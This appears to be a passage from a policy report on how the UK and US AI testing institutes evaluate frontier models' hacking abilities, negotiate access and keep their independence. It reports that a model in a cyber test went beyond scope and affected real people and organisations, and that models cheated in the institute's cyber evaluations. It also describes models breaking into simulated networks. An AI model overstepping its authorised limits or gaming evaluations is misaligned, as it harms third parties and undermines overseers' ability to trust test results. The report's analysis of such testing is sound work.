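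The scoring was also generous. Outside the hacking tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and got credit for the best of them. A mathematician who received hundreds of answers would still have to find the right one. This matters less in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

Making more attempts only partly makes up for not making longer ones. When the researchers split a fixed number of tokens among several short attempts, it helped least on tasks such as hacking, where each step depends on how earlier steps left the computer. A test that makes only short attempts can therefore miss a danger, even if it makes many of them.

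METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a note published the same month. It found that a plain score is enough when extra spending makes little difference, but that the measure has to account for spending when the difference is large. The UK institute now tests frontier models at several spending limits and reports how the results change between them.

### Deciding when to stop

Longer attempts cost more, so testers have more reason to avoid unnecessary ones. Each extra attempt reduces the margin of error by less than the one before, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. If a model succeeds half the time, 100 attempts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 takes 400 attempts.

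Most evaluations fix the number of attempts in advance and use as many on an easy task as on an uncertain one. The institute's free program optstop, which works with Inspect, adjusts the number as results come in. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains how the program keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate and a range in which the true rate probably lies, both for single tasks and for groups of tasks. The program stops making attempts when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

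Stopping early is risky when success is rare, because testers may be looking for a single success in several hundred attempts. By the formula above, ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. The program therefore requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

In trials on public benchmarks, including mathematics, science and writing, optstop cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. It can save far fewer attempts when each model attacks a simulated network only 10 or 12 times, but these tasks are so long that saving even a few is useful.

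### The simulated company networks

The institute's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. No model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

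*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Each version made only 10 attempts, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be chance. The results fit any true success rate from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one.

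The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

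AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

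| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

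Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions, by the same reasoning that gave 26% for 10 failures. Luck cannot explain the difference between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Almost any criminal who had the model without its safeguards could afford these prices.

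The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, high by the standards of the July study, would have turned at least half of the model's successes into failures.

The institute attached many qualifications to the result, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

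A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, so they could skip part of the planned attack. The error was in the network itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The comparison between the models therefore looks sound, but it is harder to know how the newer two would do against the network as designed.

Zero Energy was also small. Unlike most companies, it ran all its systems on its own premises rather than in the cloud, and it had no real users or old equipment. This could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company. Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could have improved the results.

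The runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a fairly well-secured network that nobody is monitoring, but much weaker evidence about whether it could break into the network of a company with an alert security team. The institute concluded that the runs support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber capabilities of both models.

### People, money and time

The UK institute has the skills and money to test models' hacking abilities well. It is shorter on time and on tests that stay difficult long enough to be useful.

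The institute recruited from industry from the start, which brought in people who know how developers build and test models. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, along with 23 researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at Google DeepMind.

Keeping researchers is harder, because the developers want the same people. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is very high for the British government, but leading developers can offer senior researchers several times as much once shares are included. The institute can offer early access to many companies' models and a chance to influence policy. That may be enough for some researchers, but an institute that depends on people accepting lower pay can lose all its expertise in a speciality when two or three of them leave.

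AISI gets some of the expertise it lacks from outside firms and other public bodies. SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre supplied expertise for Zero Energy, and the security company Irregular worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study of token limits. Specialist firms are useful for skills that the institute needs only occasionally.

Running the models costs relatively little. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and 100 runs would cost about $17,000. At the same price per token, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost roughly $41,000 if every attempt used the full 50 million tokens. An institute with £66 million a year can afford that for every important model. Even the US center could pay for many such tests from its $10 million, but it would have less left for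 staff to design them and interpret the results.

An institute's own computing power matters less for testing unreleased models, because the developer usually runs the model on its own machines and outside testers send it requests. The institute needs its own chips, or priority on public ones, to run models whose weights anyone can download, to train them further and to do research on safeguards.

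With more money, an institute can run more attempts in parallel, but it can do little to make a single long attempt finish sooner. The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days were enough for 12 runs with a median of 15 hours. If each run had taken almost 43 hours, as with GPT-6 Astra, the institute would have had time for only about two rounds, and little chance to fix a fault such as the setup error and start again.

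The window was also shorter than the one to two weeks that the institute's 2024 scheme allowed for a light automated test, including checking and reporting. Preparation helps, and so would testing an earlier, similar version of the model, which the institute was considering in 2024. However, the released model could be more capable than the one the staff tested.

Staff spend some of their time making the tests safe. During one of the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute then changed its security arrangements, and in October it said there was still work to do.

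The shortage of difficult tests may be the hardest to fix. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. If models improve this quickly, a team that starts building a test for today's best model may not finish it until two or three newer models have come out.

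A test is most informative when models solve part of it. In 2024 the institute recommended giving partial marks, so that testers can see a model approaching a dangerous ability before it has it. The 32 steps of The Last Ones make this possible. On Zero Energy, when only final success is counted, GPT-5.6 Sol found no solutions and its successor got a perfect score, so testers had no intermediate result to warn them. They can still use it to compare newer models by speed and cost, but they need a harder network to find out what GPT-6.2 Astra cannot do.

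## Who decides which models an institute may test?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their best models, so each company decides whether an institute may test its models, which versions it may test and for how long. During 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision, and in September the UK institute did not get to test at least one important American model.

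### What each kind of access can show

Access can mean anything from typing questions into a public chatbot to holding a full copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, or the ability to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

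The minimum access a tester can have is to the public product, which requires no special arrangement with the developer. A tester who gets usable instructions for a weapon from it has shown that a customer could do the same. A refusal is less informative, because the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it. Hurel and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that testers who see only questions and answers can also misjudge why a model responded as it did.

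Early access gives a tester much the same view of the model days or weeks before release, when a bad result can still delay the launch. If the developer keeps changing the model until release, the institute has to repeat its main tests or trust that the changes don't matter.

A version with reduced safeguards lets testers separate what a model can do from what it will do. In its cyber tests of July 2026, the UK institute used a version of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to models on general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Those runs are evidence about the underlying model, but they do not show how often customers would see the same behaviour with the safeguards on. Even with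 filters off, a low score can understate what a model can do, because its training may still make it refuse some requests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. The full text can help a tester see whether a model that failed lacked the knowledge it needed, stopped trying, or noticed that it was being tested. An admission in the text, such as a plan to cheat, is good evidence, but the absence of such an admission is weaker evidence because a model's behaviour can depend on things it never writes down.

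An institute that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see the questions. It can train the model further to find out what a thief could get a stolen copy to do, and it can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. It can also study the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Researchers cannot yet reliably infer a model's intentions from those numbers, so even full access does not let a tester declare a model safe. An institute also cannot learn anything from the weights about the filters and tools that the developer adds around the model in its product.

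Companies use some models only internally, or for months before releasing them. Testing these models shows what the developer's own staff and systems are exposed to and gives a government early warning of what the public may get next, but it provides little information about the eventual product. An institute also can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists, and an agreement to test models "before release" sets no date for testing a model that the company does not plan to release.

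### The agreements with the US center

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Howard Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

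NIST describes the agreements' terms only in outline. The center may evaluate models before and after public release and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which matters because sending a secret question to a company's ordinary servers discloses it.

Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government who work on AI and national security. This gives a small center access to experts it could not afford to employ. It also means that a developer that signs an agreement with a standards agency may be opening its model to staff from other parts of the government.

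The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, so its access was real. The quality of that access is harder to judge, because the total combines tests before and after release and could include both quick checks and evaluations that took several weeks. The total also isn't comparable with the UK institute's figure of 30 between 2023 and 2025, which Hurel and colleagues cite, because that figure counts models rather than evaluations.

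NIST's announcement contains no minimum period for testing, no list of models a company must offer and no penalty for withholding a model. The developers agreed to cooperate and could presumably stop.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route to early access on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's testing scheme deals with models' hacking ability.

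The scheme starts with the classified benchmark that Taylor mentioned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the next steps. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defends secret government systems, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order calls these models "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can prepare their defences.

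Trump's AI order does not let the government approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports. A developer can decline to take part in the review.

Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the scheme covers it, and a developer without security-cleared staff cannot check its own model against a secret threshold. A cautious company may therefore have to show the government every powerful model.

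The Federation of American Scientists' article also objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-contracted research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff with security clearances. They would be independent of the developers, since they do not rely on developers' fees, but much less independent of the defence department that sponsors them.

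### The framework of August 2026

The order required a framework for these voluntary tests by 1 August, and the White House met the deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official said only that talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

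The framework was unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and still unpublished when the policy analyst Adam Conner wrote about it for the legal website Lawfare on 13 October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

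The US government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, as the UK institute does with some of its own. But it could publish the timetable, the list of participating agencies and the rules on sharing with allies without revealing any questions.

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. CNBC had reported something similar in July 2026 in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, citing two people familiar with the matter. They said the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the administration does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

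Both accounts could be accurate, because a request from the White House can have much the same effect as a formal power. In June, the US government had temporarily used export controls to bar foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). A developer that has seen this has good reason to treat a later request as more than a suggestion.

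### The UK's voluntary access

The UK institute has relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models. It can offer developers free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and espionage that the companies do not. Developers also gain a good relationship with a government that might one day regulate them.

The arrangement worked well for a long time. The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only a small group of Anthropic's partners had access, so few other outsiders could have measured the model's hacking ability. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September.

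Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model although similar American organisations had access, according to Kelly. It was the first time the institute had not taken part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The news prompted fears that American developers were becoming more protectionist, but according to the explanation that emerged two weeks later, Washington was at least partly responsible.

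### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September 2026 Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

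The American official told Politico that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. The official also cited the developers' nationality and said the White House treated all new frontier models this way. The official did not present the request as a dispute with Britain.

The security reason is plausible, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses will find them in American networks too, and it makes sense to repair those first. It is less clear why a test by a close ally's specialists, under an agreement with the developer, would put those networks at risk. The claim about a settled policy is also hard to check. Either American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the British to test it before release, or the government was not applying the policy to every model.

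Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, but Anthropic's launch announcement had already given a partial explanation. According to Stan, it described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic therefore appears to have complied, but it has not said whether it would have shared the model if the decision had been its own.

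The institute, which depends on voluntary access and has little to gain from criticising those who grant it, responded mildly in public. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that it had not received Anthropic's latest model, but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and pointed to the tests of GPT-6 Astra (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

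Even a short American review could have prevented the UK institute from testing a model before release. If US agencies took 30 days and the developer launched the model on day 31, the institute could test it only after customers had it. Testing it earlier would require the developer to delay the launch a little, which competing developers dislike doing.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that The Telegraph credited the reversal to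 private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

The 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports do not reliably show how long the interruption lasted, because the White House made its request before Politico learned of it. The institute had lacked Mythos 5.1 since the model's launch, 40 days before the reversal became public, and it is unclear whether Anthropic supplied it afterwards. Politico described a request from the White House, while Butcher describes an order. Butcher also says the reversal restored access to Google DeepMind's models as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

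OpenAI, at least, was sharing models with the institute again a month later, when British testers ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network in the days before the model's launch. But neither government had published a rule that protects the UK's access, and two days after the reversal Conner was still asking whether the secret framework prevents such sharing.

The UK institute therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the US government. Some people propose giving the institute a legal right of access in Britain. This would remove the need for the developer's consent, but it might leave a company facing conflicting British and American demands.

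### Why developers limit access

Developers had reasons to restrict testing long before the White House intervened. Hurel and colleagues list the risks of leaked intellectual property, models being copied through reverse engineering, and tampering that makes a model worse or less safe. They found no accepted standard for how much access an evaluator needs. Some companies are fairly open, while others give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

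Theft of the weights is the most serious worry, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards and run the model without anyone watching. But Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Withholding the weights from testers therefore leaves the original copies exposed, though it avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. Testers can do most of their work through a connection to the developer's servers.

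Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means. A tester who reads a model's full reasoning, or the company's notes on how it was trained, may learn something valuable to a rival. Staff move between institutes and companies, and they take what they know with them. Confidentiality agreements help, but they can stop a tester from explaining a result to the public.

Delay costs developers money, and they may lose their lead. Before the June order, industry representatives argued that a longer review would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Even 30 days is a long time for a company like OpenAI, which planned launches in both September and October. Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers access before the model is finished, but the testers then work on a less final version.

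The UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 gave developers another reason for caution. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, though Anthropic says this practice has since ended. A developer that hands over a model with fewer safeguards depends on the testers to contain it and may share the blame if they fail.

### The RUSI proposals for safer access

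Hurel and colleagues based their proposals on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations, involving 39 experts in total from companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google, one of the companies that grant access to their models, helped pay for the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators, but an institute that asks for the same access creates many of the same risks.

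The authors break access down by what a tester can see or change. The table below simplifies their list.

| Part of the system | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Final answers and refusals | Full written reasoning; the probability of each possible next token | Raw outputs and internal activations |
| Reading the model's internals | None | Selected activations and some facts about the design | All weights, design details and internal states |
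| Changing the model | None | Further training | Any change, including to safety controls |
| Settings | Basic documents, if the developer shares them | Standing instructions and test settings | All settings used in the product |
| Training and test data | Minimal documents | Descriptions of the data; earlier test results | The data and the developer's threat models |
| Tools and connections | A basic connection to the model | Ability to run code; wider access | Full infrastructure and network settings |
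| Computers that run the model | None | Some server settings | Full hardware and network details |

An institute's access to a model rarely fits a single category. For example, a developer can switch off safeguards on its own servers and then let testers send questions as usual. This version of the model is very useful for measuring its abilities, but the testers never hold the weights and cannot change them.

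The paper's main tool is an access–risk matrix, which gives a rough severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven risks. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon.

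A developer can use such a matrix to choose precautions that fit the request. If an institute only wants to send questions to a model, theft of the weights is a small concern, and a stolen password or an account that nobody closed is a bigger one. Login details that expire when the test ends would remove much of that risk. If the institute wants the weights, theft becomes the main concern, and the two sides might agree to keep the model on isolated computers in a guarded building.

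Hurel and colleagues sort the precautions into technical, procedural and contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They borrow principles from ordinary computer security, such as giving people no more access than a task requires, limiting how long they have it, and planning as if an intruder will get in. They also want developers and evaluators to agree on common names for levels of access and to revise the scheme as threats change.

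This would make it harder for a developer to refuse access by citing security in general terms, because an institute could ask which risk the developer had in mind and offer a specific precaution. But the authors deliberately do not define how much access is sufficient. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models promise outside evaluators sufficient access, including to versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code likewise does not define what counts as appropriate.

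Better security at the UK institute would probably not have prevented the September 2026 interruption either. The White House official cited the security of American systems and the nationality of the companies, and did not accuse the institute of handling models carelessly.

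## How independent are the institutes of companies and of their own governments?

An institute can be independent of the companies and still have to do what ministers want, or the other way round. To judge its independence, readers can check separately who funds it, who appoints and dismisses its head, who chooses what it tests, who can block publication, where its staff come from and go to, and whether its access to models depends on the developers' goodwill.

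| | UK institute | US center | Canada's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | The government | The Commerce Department, which removed one director after four days | The government |
| Who chooses what to test | Staff, within ministers' priorities | Staff, within the commerce secretary's priorities; two White House officials reportedly help manage the center | The industry department for its own projects; outside researchers propose others |
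| Who can block publication | Ministers, presumably; staff select which results to publish | White House officials, who halted reports on models in June 2026 | Ministers, presumably |
| Where expertise comes from | Developers, universities and the intelligence services | Government science and other agencies; briefly a director from a developer | Mostly public research bodies and universities |
| Does access depend on goodwill? | Yes, except for models anyone can download | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception, but testing unreleased models is not among its listed tasks |

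The entries marked "presumably" are inferences. Both institutes are offices inside government departments, so a minister could probably order them not to publish a report. Reporters have documented such an order only at the American center.

Public funding protects the institutes from developers, who cannot cut their budgets, but not from their own governments. The US center's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, which limits what it can do without help. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The center borrows specialists from other agencies, which have their own priorities.

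### How voluntary access could soften a report

A developer that dislikes an institute's report can refuse to share its next model. The institute's staff know this, so even without a threat they might avoid a subject that would embarrass the developer, describe a bad result gently, or delay publishing it until the developer has fixed the fault. Delay is often the right decision, because publishing a working jailbreak helps criminals. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell caution from favouritism.

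There is some pressure in the other direction. A developer that withdrew after a critical report would seem to have something to hide, especially if its competitors kept cooperating, and an institute that never found anything wrong would struggle to justify its budget. But a developer can usually give another reason for withdrawing, such as security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude from the withholding of models in September that the UK institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

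The UK's AI Security Institute also works with the companies it tests. It says its close collaborations give it privileged access to developers' approaches and let it support their safety decisions, and it has signed an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind. Working together probably makes the models safer, but a tester who helped a company design a safeguard has a personal interest in finding that it works. American law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit for much the same reason.

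There is no direct evidence that an institute has softened a finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because outsiders see only what the institute publishes.

The UK institute has published results that were unwelcome to developers. It described an automated way to defeat the best-defended safeguards, and it reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its report on the two Astra models' success against the Zero Energy network is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating and a company may not mind customers learning how capable its product is. Findings of failed safeguards or dishonest models are stronger evidence because they don't promote the developer's product.

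Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, a figure they take from its parent department's annual report. This count shows that the tests find faults, but not how serious the faults were or whether the institute was as frank in public as it was with the developer.

One way to check an institute's independence is to compare how it treats models it needs permission to test with how it treats models it can download. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured the hacking ability of both kinds, and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Giving every model the same tests leaves little room for favouritism in the scores, although staff still choose the subject of the tests and decide what to publish.

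The American center's best-known public criticism has been of Chinese models. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised the center's public work and cited two evaluations, both of DeepSeek models. The center can test these models without DeepSeek's permission, so it risks little by criticizing them. But Budd chose the examples to make a point about competition with China, so they do not establish that the center went easy on American companies.

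### Staff who have worked for developers

Several people who built up the UK institute came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, came from government, where he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

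Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to deal with. A researcher who left a developer may still own shares in it, and these are worth more if its models sell well. An institute can require staff to sell such shares, or keep those staff off tests of their former employer's models. Shared assumptions are harder to address. Someone who spent years at a developer may have absorbed, without noticing, its view of which risks are serious and how much testing is enough.

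Staff may also hope to work for a developer later, particularly since the leading companies pay several times as much. This could make them reluctant to offend a future employer. But finding a serious fault that the company's own testers missed is a good way to get hired, so the hope of a job could make their reports either more lenient or more critical.

There is little evidence on where institute staff go next. Leung has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution while serving as the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Taylor, from the original American team, now runs a company. Two cases are too few to show a pattern; that would take a record of everyone who left, where they went and how soon they started dealing with their old colleagues.

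Supporters of hiring from industry argue that institutes cannot get the expertise they need any other way. This is largely true of elicitation and safeguards research, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on models as large as theirs, but it is less true of chemistry, statistics or network security. An institute can therefore recruit from developers where it has to and control conflicts of interest with rules on owning shares and on who tests which company. If it relied instead on people who know less about the models, a developer could mislead them more easily.

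### The dismissal of Collin Burns

In the United States, a director may have lost his job because of his connection with a developer. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to lead the center in April 2026, and removed him after four days in the job. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

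Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Howard Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Sources told The Washington Post the same thing, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). The explanation is plausible because the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

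A government could reasonably worry about putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic and its competitors. But the department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. It did not publicly give this conflict of interest as its reason.

Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He gave no public reason, so his departure is not evidence of political pressure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*) and has done both jobs since. An acting director with another agency to run has less time for the center, and probably less standing to resist instructions from above.

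### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies.

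The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, or test questions that would help someone make a weapon, but a weaker reason to withhold every report. For example, the UK institute published its Zero Energy results in December, including the cost and duration of the attacks, without instructions for carrying them out.

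Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. According to the Brennan Center, the order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for classified testing. Some officials told the Journal that this gave a new group work the government's AI testing center was already doing. Including the infrastructure agency was odd, because it had lost a third of its staff under the same administration.

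OpenAI had called for the center to be strengthened the week before the halt, so it is unclear whether the halt was meant to please developers. A company may want a stronger center for its own reasons, such as preferring one federal tester to separate rules in every state, but the request does not suggest that OpenAI wanted the center silenced.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, their questions came in August, but Budd had already written to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June. He supported the security agencies' involvement and asked that the center be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers and companies use it.

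In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to explain how it assessed frontier models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross, possibly because it was unclear to them who was in charge.

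Khanna wrote on 13 August about the missing leadership and said the center had also stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. This is hard to explain as protection for American developers, who would benefit from such findings, and the information would not help anyone build a weapon.

The Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research. The center did release its draft guide to measuring uplift that month, so the halt seems to cover results for particular models and not work on methods. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about the government's testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had agreed in September to produce documents about the framework after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project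 sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

### The move towards the White House

The administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information reported the plan on 12 October 2026, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official told the outlet that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month the department dismissed Burns, so the White House was apparently involved in running the center well before it planned the transfers.

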